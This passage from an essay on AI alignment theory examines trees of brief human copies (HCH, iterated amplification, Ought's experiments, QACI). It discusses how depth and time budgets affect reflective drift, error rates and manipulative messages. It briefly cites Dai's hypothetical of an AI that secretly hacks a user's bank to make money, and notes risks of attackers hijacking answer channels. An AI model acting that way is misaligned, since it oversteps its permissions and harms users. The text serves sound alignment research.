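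Suppose Giovanni has 40 moral beliefs. They form 9,880 groups of three, and if each copy spent ten minutes on one group, checking them all would take about 1,650 hours of thinking in total. With ten sub-questions per copy, that takes a tree of depth 4. Checking all 658,008 groups of five takes depth 6. Few people would ever examine their beliefs so thoroughly, so a tree of brief copies may do better than a single person. A shallow tree may not, since a tree of depth 2 has only 100 copies on its bottom level.

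Deciding which belief to give up is harder. Giovanni would give up the third, but that belief may support others, such as the belief that strangers abroad matter as much as neighbours. A copy with a working day can spend 12 minutes on each of the 40 beliefs and still compare them in one sitting. A ten-minute copy has 15 seconds for each, so it has to rely on other copies' summaries of the consequences of each choice.

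Splitting can also hide a conflict. Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose her copies choose a city for her to visit by knockout, as in the earlier holiday example, and each copy sees only one pair. If New York meets San Francisco first, New York wins that match but then loses to Los Angeles. If San Francisco meets Los Angeles first, New York wins overall, and if Los Angeles meets New York first, San Francisco wins overall. The order of the matches decides where Francene goes, even though every copy reports her preference correctly.

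More time per copy would not prevent this, because a copy could study one pair for a month and never learn of the third city. The work has to be divided differently. One option resembles a method that Stephen Campbell proposed in a 2006 thesis for comparing whole lives in pairs, with points to settle ties and circles. If copies compared all three pairs of cities, each city would win once and lose once, and the copy who received the results would see that something was wrong.

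### Unfamiliar lives

Like learning calculus, discussed earlier, learning that changes what people care about can take longer than a copy has. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny wants to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that donating the money to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives, and he would donate it if he pictured this vividly or saw the effects himself. A ten-minute copy can read a page about one family. A day-long copy could read several families' accounts and think about them, which would probably move him more, but neither copy has time to spend a year in a village where the charity works.

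If idealized judgment requires experience of every life open to a person, no plausible amount of time is enough. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that the requirement makes no sense even for an imaginary adviser with unlimited time. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrated the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person has to be one sort of person to appreciate the first life and another sort to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

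*Against utilitarianism*, by the writer Gwern, outlines Sobel's version of the argument, which fits the choice between long and short thinking surprisingly well. An adviser who tries out many lives might live them one after another and remember them all, so that memories of earlier lives affect how they experience later ones. Or the adviser might forget each life before starting the next, in which case their verdicts may disagree and someone has to combine them.

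By the time a single person thinking for a long time considers the hundredth argument, the previous 99 have changed how it strikes them. A tree reduces this problem by giving each argument to a copy with a fresh mind, but then no copy has considered them all. Giving each copy more time lets it consider more arguments, but also gives the earlier ones more chance to change how it sees the later ones.

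The objections are much weaker if an idealized judge may sometimes be wrong, as Gwern suggested. The tree then needs a reasonable way to combine verdicts, not a perfect one. A commenter added that an account of a person's good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to settle every case. Another reply Gwern collected is that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it without living it. If so, copies could work from written descriptions, whatever the tree's time budget.

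### Skills that need the whole problem

A person can write down the facts of a life but may be unable to write down what they know about judging it. Wei Dai's example of such knowledge is translation. Bilingual people learn from many sentences and cannot inspect most of what they have learned. They can only read a sentence and see what translation comes to mind. A copy that receives only the French word "avocat" cannot tell whether to write "lawyer" or "avocado".

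In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that the same is true of understanding what someone wants. When Dai tries to be helpful, he forms a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and people in general. He uses it to interpret the request, then weighs the request against the person's values and their need to stay in control. He could not write down most of this process. Copies who each handled a fragment of the request would take it too literally and often miss that it had a second meaning.

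This is mainly an argument against small messages. A person can read a sentence in seconds, so a ten-minute copy can translate it using everything they know. The time limit matters when the whole problem is long. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a 100,000-word novel takes over six hours to read. A copy with an eight-hour day would have less than two hours left to think about it, and a ten-minute copy would not get past the first chapter.

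Short, shallow trees may handle questions about a person's own values better than Dai's argument suggests, because every copy remembers the person's life up to the moment of copying and doesn't have to read a description of what the person loves or finds cruel. But a copy also needs to understand the situation it is judging, and if the details are spread across hundreds of messages, no copy ever makes a moral judgment with all of them in mind.

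Christiano accepted that dividing tasks would lose some abilities, but proposed dividing them anyway. In his account of security amplification, repeated splitting replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions. The tree's translations would get worse, and eventually it might only be able to suggest consulting a French dictionary.

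Christiano asked whether the impoverished overseer would still be universal, meaning that enough copies, suitably arranged, could become arbitrarily good at reasoning even if they lacked particular knowledge. If so, the copies could relearn French from books and experts, and a table of one person's replies to simple questions would contain a core from which any amount of reasoning could be built. He expected such a core to reproduce the way people go about answering philosophical questions, but not to contain the answers.

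Dai had two objections to relying on outside experts. First, if the low-level copies only follow instructions literally, it is unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a machine directly on the outside material. Second, consulting an expert brings back the original dilemma, because a long exchange might corrupt the expert, while a series of short questions would miss whatever the expert knows only as a whole.

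Using the tree as a definition raises a further difficulty. A person who loses their French can use a dictionary, but no reference work records their own sense of when a joke becomes cruel. Only that person can judge this, and they need to see the whole joke and its setting. This is a reason to give each copy a complete case to judge wherever possible, even if the copy has only ten minutes.

Christiano did not regard every misunderstanding as a failure of his approach. Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He thought it was easy enough to avoid, and not severe enough to stop the AI and its user from getting back on course. That is a reasonable answer for an assistant whose user can correct it, but nobody can correct a definition. If the tree misunderstands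 what the person values, the definition counts that misunderstanding as the person's idealized judgment.

### One long thinker or many brief ones

People who find the tree plausible often picture it as equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. One participant in an online discussion illustrated this with someone deciding where to buy a house. The buyer would consider hundreds of cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each, and dozens of features such as safety, price and things to do. With 200 cities, 25 neighbourhoods per city and 20 features, one person would have to make 100,000 checks, which at ten minutes each would take about eight years of full-time work. Separate copies could do the checks, and others could combine the results for each neighbourhood and compare the 5,000 neighbourhoods in a 13-round knockout.

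Another participant had asked where the idea of equivalence came from, and saw no reason to expect a tree to behave like a long-lived thinker. The others largely gave up the claim that the two are literally equivalent. One said that building safe AI requires only that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, and that comparing the team to a long thinker makes this easier to believe. Another pointed out that people tend to assume a long thinker would keep their values, but that this can't be assumed of a tree. It isn't guaranteed for a person who lives 10,000 years either.

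Christiano had made a related concession in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky compared it there to a neural network that plays Go and improves its moves a little by running for longer. If the network's play stops improving after a while, training a second network to imitate the longer runs won't help, because there is no outside measure of which moves are better. Values raise the same problem, since a tree's copies can check a sum in several ways but have only their own opinions to go on when the question is one of value.

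Matching an expert's ability is therefore not enough for idealized judgment, since two equally able thinkers can want different things. Someone who spent eight years visiting neighbourhoods would probably discover that they cared about something missing from their list, such as hearing children play outside in the evening. A copy checking house prices might notice this too, but the copy would have to report it unasked, the copies above would have to recognise that it mattered, and somebody would have to send out 5,000 more checks. Copies near the top, who have little time and have already used most of it, may prefer to finish the task they started.

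A participant in another discussion was more specific about what might be lost. On this view, a person's understanding consists of a very large number of mental processes that are mostly inactive, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code works the same on Windows and Mac because other processes will catch the exceptions, such as differences in how the two systems write file paths. Similarly, someone in a meeting may sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that they tried last week without success. A copy in a tree can't object in this way, because it delivers its report and leaves before the idea comes up.

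The person who replied thought the problem might be solvable. After watching their own thinking closely, they agreed that it felt like waiting for the right idea to appear. But people also steer their thinking by choosing sub-questions, and a tree can do that too. A tree does worse than a single learner to the extent that splitting the work adds overhead. That overhead can be large, because people often don't know how to divide a topic until they have thought about it for a long time.

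A tree could also bring back the listeners. Suppose its copies have recorded 10,000 findings. Whenever somebody makes a proposal, the tree could give each finding to a separate copy and ask whether it bears on the proposal. At two minutes each, this takes a total of 333 hours per proposal, which doesn't matter if nobody has to run the tree. The tree would notice if a proposal repeated an idea that failed last week, but it would miss a vague unease that last week's copy felt and never wrote down.

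A copy with a day keeps that unease until evening, while a copy with ten minutes loses it almost at once. But every copy has all the processes the person had at the moment of copying, so even the briefest can hold the person's original outlook as a whole. No copy has lived through the changes the tree has produced since then. The revised outlook exists only in writing, and each new copy reads it for the first time, still holding the old convictions.

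### Thinking long enough to become someone else

That arrangement has the advantage of limiting reflective drift, in which a person's values change during long thinking in ways they would not have endorsed at the start. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This "galaxy Joe" admits that he cannot explain its appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith suspects there may be no fact that settles whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien.

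Less exotic examples raise the same doubt. Carlsmith supposes that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether their idealized self would read the book. They may consider the change brainwashing before they read it, though they would consider it an insight afterwards. The time budget could unintentionally settle this. A day-long copy can read the whole novel and become an egoist, while ten-minute copies can read only a chapter each, which may convert none of them.

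The case for brief copies is that we have seen what people do with ten minutes or a working day, but not with a thousand years of solitary thought. Carlsmith says he trusts a galaxy brain less than an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and rewind events but is not much cleverer than he is.

The ghost has unlimited time, however, so it is an imperfect guide to short time budgets. Carlsmith trusts it because he can imagine what it is like. He becomes less confident when the ghosts copy and modify themselves and build whole civilizations that develop interests he cannot follow. A vast tree of ten-minute copies doesn't modify anyone, but it resembles the civilization more than the solitary ghost in size and organisation.

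Carlsmith also considers a definition much like a tree, in which ten copies think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He asks why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years. Nobody can defend a time budget or a depth limit as the point where thinking becomes fully ideal, because one more year or one more level of checking might always expose a mistake. Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which imagined advisers to trust. Someone who would rather trust advisers they can understand could make a limit part of that choice.

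### Whether a tree of brief copies can drift

In the comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Dai and Christiano discussed drift when an AI helps its user think about values. Christiano wanted the AI to serve the user's current wishes, including wishes about how their values should develop, so that the user would be no worse off than with ordinary reflection. Dai objected that small errors about those wishes could compound. If the AI persuades the user of a mistaken value, it will then serve that value, and nothing will bring it back towards the original one.

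A simple calculation shows how much that pull matters. Suppose 0 stands for the person's starting values and 100 for a complete replacement of them. Each round of thinking moves the values by 0.1, too little to notice. After 1,000 rounds, the values are entirely replaced if every move goes in the same direction, but are typically only about 3 points from the start if the directions are random. If every move goes in the same direction but the pull then removes a tenth of the distance from the start in each round, the values settle 0.9 points away, however many rounds follow. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure values on such a scale.

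A single long thinker may have no such pull, because the person who judges each change has already accepted all the earlier ones. In a tree, each copy starts again from 0, but the tree's written conclusions can still drift. Suppose copies pass around a statement of the person's principles, and each improves it slightly, checking only whether the new version is better than the last. The statement can then move as far as a long thinker's values, even though no copy's own values have moved.

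A depth limit does little to prevent this. A copy can ask its ten sub-questions in sequence, sending the statement to each new copy only after the previous one has revised it. At depth 3, the statement can pass through 1,000 bottom-level copies one after another, which takes only 167 hours of thinking at ten minutes each.

The safeguard is to have each copy compare the statement with its own convictions as well as with the previous version. Short-lived copies are well suited to this because they have no time to acquire other convictions. A copy who reads that happiness doesn't matter will probably object, even if each of the 300 revisions that led there looked like an improvement.

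But the same safeguard resists changes that the person ought to make. Suppose the person at the centre is a slaveholder in 1800. Each copy starts with a slaveholder's convictions, and the tree would have to change them within that copy's time budget. Ten minutes is very little time for that, though a day might be enough for an honest reader. Such a tree resembles the versions of reflective equilibrium that give priority to the starting judgments. It leaves little room for DePaul's conversions, so anyone who thinks good reflection sometimes requires a conversion has a strong reason to prefer longer budgets.

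Shemmer suggests a way to allow some large changes but not all. An informed self may recommend only what it could in principle justify to the actual self, or else to someone the actual self has reason to trust. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The actual self could reasonably decline to convert, so the informed self should not recommend conversion. Shemmer argues that this is the most coherent reading of Railton's view, but that it falls short of what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

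A tree applies something like this test at every level, because each answer goes to a copy who still has the starting outlook. The time budget limits how long a justification can be. In ten minutes, a copy can accept a conclusion only if it is close to what they already believe or if they trust the copies who checked it. In a day, they can read an argument as long as a short book, which may be enough for many moral arguments. Galaxy Joe would fail the test with any budget, however, because he can justify his ideal world only to minds unlike Carlsmith's.

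It also matters which version of the person sets the standard. Armstrong's example is a billionaire who is becoming senile and wants help to write his will as he would have written it in his prime. He underestimates how senile he is and remembers his prime inaccurately. His valet could serve the man as he is, the man as he was, or the man he imagines he was. In a tree, whoever decides when to copy the person makes this choice, and short time budgets keep the copies close to how the person was then, even if that was a bad moment to choose.

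### Experiments with more time

Experiments on moral judgment mostly compare seconds with minutes. Suter and Hertwig, in *Time and moral judgment* (2011), found that people who answered quickly were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, but only in dilemmas where the sacrifice was an especially severe violation. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that time pressure affected neither their judgments in such dilemmas nor how much they gave to charity. Any effect of a few more minutes on familiar dilemmas is probably small, but these experiments do not compare ten minutes with a day.

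Deliberative polls come closer to a day-long budget. They bring together a cross-section of the public, usually for a weekend, to read balanced briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups. In 2019 one such event, America in One Room, gathered more than 500 American voters. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found that participants' policy views changed considerably compared with a control group's, and that supporters of the two parties moved closer together on the most divisive proposals.

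A few days can therefore be enough for people to change their minds about political questions they had probably thought about for years. But the participants spent the weekend with strangers whose lives and opinions differed from their own, whereas a copy in a consultation tree can discuss the question only with other copies of the same person.

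## Setting depth and time together

If changing one's mind takes a weekend, one person could think for the whole weekend, or a tree could divide the same hours among many copies who each think briefly. One alignment researcher explained iterated amplification as if the difference didn't matter, with each round giving the same person twice as long to think. Someone who starts with one day has 8,192 days, or about 22 years, after 13 rounds. The researcher hoped this would be enough to match whatever another adult had learned in a lifetime. A tree of depth 12, in which each copy works for a day and asks two sub-questions, has 8,191 copies and so contains almost the same amount of thinking.

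If the factored cognition hypothesis held without exception, adding one level to such a tree would help as much as doubling the time budget. In practice, how often the same amount of thinking fails can depend on the size of the pieces it is divided into.

### Three hundred short copies or twelve long ones

With an error rate of 0.001 per copy and no correction, the earlier group of 300 ten-minute copies fails about 26% of the time, and the 12 one-hour copies that do the same useful work fail 1.2% of the time. There are 25 times as many short copies, so the short group matches the long group's failure rate only if each short copy's error rate is about 25 times lower, or roughly one in 25,000.

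Simpler questions could make it that low. In the receipt experiment, adding one price at a time halved the share of wrong totals to about 5%, or roughly 0.5% for each of the ten prices. That is a twentieth of the rate for a whole receipt, although each piece was a tenth of the size. But nobody in that experiment had to hand work over to someone else.

The longer a copy works, the more likely it is to make a mistake in its thinking, but handover mistakes, such as misreading the question, can happen once per copy no matter how briefly it works. In the table, the error rate of a one-hour copy is fixed at 0.001, and the share of its mistakes that come from the handover varies.

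| Share of a one-hour copy's mistakes made in the handover | 300 ten-minute copies fail | 12 one-hour copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A tenth | 4% | 1.2% |
| Half | 14% | 1.2% |
| All | 26% | 1.2% |

Even if the handover causes only a tenth of the mistakes, the short copies fail more than three times as often. The handover probably causes a small share of the mistakes on "What is 300 * 5019?", which is hard to misread, and a large share on a question like whether a reviewer admires a film.

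Easier checking would also help. With three sub-questions per copy, 12 or 13 copies make a tree of depth 2, while 300 copies nearly fill a tree of depth 5. If each copy catches three quarters of the wrong replies it receives, the failure rates based on the earlier figures are 0.2% and 0.3%, so the extra levels barely raise the failure rate. But a ten-minute copy has only two useful minutes for all its work, whereas an hour-long copy can spend five minutes checking each of three replies and still have more than half an hour left.

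A more careful person would not change the comparison, because the same person fills both trees and both error rates would fall together. Splitting the work does not help with shared errors either. If the person misunderstands a word, every copy will misunderstand it, whether there are 12 copies or 300.

The time budget also limits the shape of the tree. If each copy has 8 minutes of overhead and takes a minute and a half to write a sub-question and read the reply, a ten-minute copy can ask only one, and 300 such copies would form a single chain. A copy needs at least 11 minutes to ask two questions, not counting time for its own thinking. With less time than that, adding levels only lengthens the chain.

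### A chain of copies who leave notes

If a copy can ask for help only once, it might as well hand over the whole problem. Ought's arrangement, in which people take turns on a single task, works this way. Each copy receives the original question and the previous copy's partial answer and notes, improves the answer and notes, and passes everything on.

Every copy in the chain therefore sees the original question. If the third copy misunderstands it, the two-hundredth can reread it and notice the mistake, which a copy far down a tree usually cannot do. The risk in a chain is that the notes lose information. A 15-minute copy who spends half the time reading gets through about 2,000 words, so everything earlier copies learned has to fit into that length, however long the chain is.

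A manipulative message also has more readers in a deeper tree. In a tree of depth 3 with 1,111 copies, a message from the bottom must get past three readers to reach the final answer. In a chain of 1,111 copies, a message from halfway along has 555 later readers. Any of them may delete it, but they are all copies of the same person, so an argument that gets past the first few may well get past the rest.

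A chain of handovers can grow to any length without any copy consulting another, so a depth limit does not restrict it. Ought notes that, with pointers, even a chain can in principle carry out any computation. Each copy performs one step, as in Hubinger's proof about strong trees. Anyone who relies on a depth limit for safety therefore also has to limit the number of handovers, for instance with a call budget.

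### Workspaces that stay open

In an ordinary tree, a workspace closes when its copy replies, and any mistake in it is final. Ought's scheme of revisable replies keeps workspaces open. Workers can reword both sub-questions and replies, and they pass if they see nothing to improve.

This relies less on the top copy, whose mistakes would otherwise always spoil the answer. It also makes budgeting easier, because a worker can give a sub-question a few calls at first and add more if it proves hard, instead of guessing in advance. Ought offers this only as a best guess about how budgets could work.

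The risk is that a visitor can also make things worse. Suppose that each visit spoils a sound workspace with probability *a* and repairs a faulty one with probability *c*. After many visits, the chance that the workspace is faulty settles at

*a*/(*a* + *c*).

If *a* is 2% and *c* is 50%, that is about 4%. If visits are so short that a worker repairs a fault only 10% of the time, it rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but in this model further visits never lower the result, so they cannot make up for visits too short to find the fault. Ought suspected a connection between revision and error correction but left it as an open question.

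Deleting text keeps a workspace short enough to read, but a worker who sees only the latest version may bring back an idea that somebody rejected ten visits earlier. A person who had worked on the problem throughout would remember why the idea failed.

Each worker sees at most one workspace, so a program has to choose which workspace gets attention next. Because visits are limited, its choices affect which mistakes anyone finds.

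### Asking the same copy again

Strong HCH lets a copy return to another copy it has already consulted. In Ought's version, every reply comes with a pointer to the replying copy as it was just after the reply, and older pointers keep working. A questioner who thinks a conversation went wrong at the third reply can go back to the copy as it was after the second and ask something else.

Having one copy answer several messages saves a lot of overhead. Five separate ten-minute copies have 10 useful minutes between them. Suppose one copy instead answers five messages, with ten minutes for each. It remembers the background, so if each follow-up takes only 3 minutes of reading and writing, it has 30 useful minutes. It also remembers vague doubts that it never wrote down.

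The time budget also needs a rule for whether "15 minutes" means 15 minutes per reply or 15 minutes in total. If it applies to each reply, a copy who answers 100 messages thinks for 25 hours with the whole conversation in memory. Reflective drift and slow persuasion, which short budgets were supposed to limit, can then return even though the official budget is 15 minutes.

A participant in an online discussion took this further. In iterated amplification, the person's helper is a trained model that may already be more capable than the person alone. If the person can question the same helper indefinitely, they have little reason to divide the problem among several. One long conversation then replaces the tree, and factored cognition no longer explains why the scheme should work. The participant thought the scheme might still work, but that keeping the division of labour would require discouraging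 such conversations, perhaps by telling the person not to have them. On this view, repeated consultation gives up some security for more capability.

A cap on follow-ups would make that trade-off explicit. A cap of zero gives weak HCH, and a cap of several thousand gives something close to a single person thinking for a long time.

A questioner who can return a copy to an earlier state can ask it a leading question and a neutral one from the same starting point, and see whether the wording changed the answer. But a questioner who wants a particular answer can also keep going back until the copy gives it, and the copy would not know how many times it had disagreed.

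### Inspecting the whole tree

Ought's command that turns the whole tree into data can also show a copy the questions above its own. A copy who doesn't know whether to answer in miles or kilometres could read those questions to find out what the number is for, without messaging the copy who asked.

Inspecting a tree takes more total time when each inspector has little time. Suppose a tree has 1,111 workspaces of 500 words each. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a ten-minute copy can read only one workspace in its two useful minutes, so reading the whole tree once takes 1,111 copies, as many as the tree contains. About 40 one-hour copies could do the same job. Each would see about 27 workspaces together, so it would be much more likely to notice if two of them conflict.

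Access to the whole tree also weakens a defence against manipulation. Christiano's security amplification relies on sub-questions that don't reveal which question led to them. A copy who opens the questions above its own learns this, and is exposed to any attack they contain. The copy might also open a branch where another copy has already written something dangerous. Letting only a few designated copies inspect the tree would limit this exposure, but the tree would then depend heavily on them.

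### One slow copy at the top

Copies can have different time budgets. In a tree of depth 3 with ten sub-questions per copy, giving every copy a working month of 160 hours takes about 178,000 hours in total. Giving the month only to the top copy, and an hour to each of the other 1,110, takes 1,270 hours.

Giving the top copy more time can also reduce the number of levels needed. At a minute and a half per consultation, it could question all 1,110 copies directly in about 28 hours, turning a tree of depth 3 into one of depth 1. Each reply then has one reader instead of up to three, and that reader has time to reconsider the question, compare distant parts of the problem and ask again.

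In iterated amplification, this arrangement doesn't require month-long training examples. Developers could train the model on people who work for an hour, and the actual person could then spend a month consulting it.

The copies below would still lack the time to learn a difficult subject. The slow copy at the top faces the other dangers. It reads more than a thousand replies with no copy in between to stop a manipulative one. Its values might also drift during its month, and there is no copy above it to notice.

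The opposite arrangement gives the copies in the middle a long time and the copy at the top a short time, so that the top copy reads their conclusions with the person's original outlook. This guards against drift much as Shemmer's requirement of justification does, and it has the same disadvantage, since the top copy may reject a change that the person ought to make.

### Christiano's hundred years

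Turning idealized judgment into a formal goal for an AI requires deciding how long the imagined person thinks. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early attempt. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work out what to value, instead of listing the values. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

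His informal example was a person who thinks for 100 years. A reader commenting on *formalizing value extrapolation* asked him to imagine being that person. Someone kidnaps you, puts you in a box and tells you to spend the rest of your life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract you or change your values. If the simulation ended as soon as you answered, you might think mostly about your approaching death.

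Christiano replied that the example was not quite right. In the actual proposal, the person has unlimited computing power. They would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community of copies of themselves or simulations of other people. The person inside decides how to organise this community, so the definition sets neither a depth nor a time per copy.

A proponent of this approach explained elsewhere that the thinking should continue until one would expect it to have settled. Using the goal need not take much computation even if the duration is long, because the AI only has to predict the person's conclusion, not simulate the century. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted this would hold in practice and feared that an AI might use up the universe's resources to find out what the person would say.

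Because the person is free to choose the structure, their first decisions are very important. Commenters pointed out that people who build their own surroundings from nothing may be changed by them, and that small early choices could lead to very different results. They added that someone with unlimited computing power has endless ways to put off the work, perhaps starting by creating some attractive company. Another commenter thought it far too hard for one person to build a productive society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano himself noted that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of how much people in such situations matter.

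A tree with fixed settings avoids that burden because nobody inside has to design it, but its designers have to choose the settings before anyone has done the thinking.

### One day at a time

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) start from a much shorter period of one day. An AI sends its user a large file of random data, and the user thinks for the day and sends back a file with an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the first file had contained a question instead, such as what goal the AI should pursue.

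A day is too short to settle that, so the user can return a formula instead of a final answer. The formula includes another interval, in which the same user, at the same moment in their life, receives a file with the progress so far. The simplest form is a chain of copies who each work for a day and leave notes for the next, until one of them declares the answer finished. The user can also ask for fifty chains with different starting ideas and one more copy to combine the results. As in Christiano's proposal, the people inside choose the structure, but each of them starts fresh and has only a day.

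A hundred years of thinking would take about 36,500 copies that each work for one day. A single person thinking for that long would remember all of it, but their values may change. The copies all start with the user's original values, although the notes they pass on may drift.

Waiting for replies is not a problem in this design, because the user describes what should happen next and a new copy, rather than the user, deals with the result. Ought's workaround is similar, in that a person writes the instructions for combining answers in advance.

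In one illustration of QACI, each file holds a gigabyte, or about 170 million words. A person reading for eight hours would cover less than a thousandth of that. Leake suggested that the file could instead contain software that each copy improves and the next copy uses to find what it needs. Even so, one commenter described the result as a serial processor with a sharp bottleneck between steps.

Leake proposed longer intervals and intervals for several people as possible extensions. QACI needs only one real interval, unlike iterated amplification, so the work of collecting training examples is no reason to limit it to a day. A commenter thought that six months with the whole alignment community would be more likely to work than a few hours with one person, but that it would make other problems worse. The imagined user lives in a simulated version of the real world, where somebody else might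 build a dangerous AI that takes over the answer channel, and six months leaves far more time for that than a day.

Short intervals require many handovers, any of which can fail. During an imagined day, the user might be hit by a truck, or spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense. If such an accident happens once in a million days, a chain of a million days has a 63% chance of failing. Leake proposed asking 1,000 copies slightly different versions of each question and combining their answers. This would deal with accidents. Leake had no solution for ideas that might spread from copy to copy, but thought them unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

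The mathematical version no longer mentions a day. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define the answer as a file that appears at some point in the future of the world where the user received the question. The file carries a code calculated from both question and answer, so an answer to one question cannot be mistaken for an answer to another. An answer that appears after twice as many steps of the simulated universe gets about a quarter of the weight, other things being equal. Leake and Persson prefer the nearest match in time so that an attacker cannot plant a similar file elsewhere and have the definition select it. The user can therefore take longer than a day, but the formula gives quicker answers more weight, for reasons unrelated to how long good reflection takes.

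The definition sets no limit on the number of intervals either, so the problem of circular answers returns. A critic imagined a user who always returns the formula "one minus whatever QACI answers to this question", a numerical form of the "say the opposite" rule. The critic argued that a formal language cannot contain a complete definition of its own meaning, so the user's formulas cannot refer freely to QACI. The suggested repair was to define QACI in levels, where formulas at each level refer only to lower levels. This again limits depth, although the levels could continue beyond every finite number.
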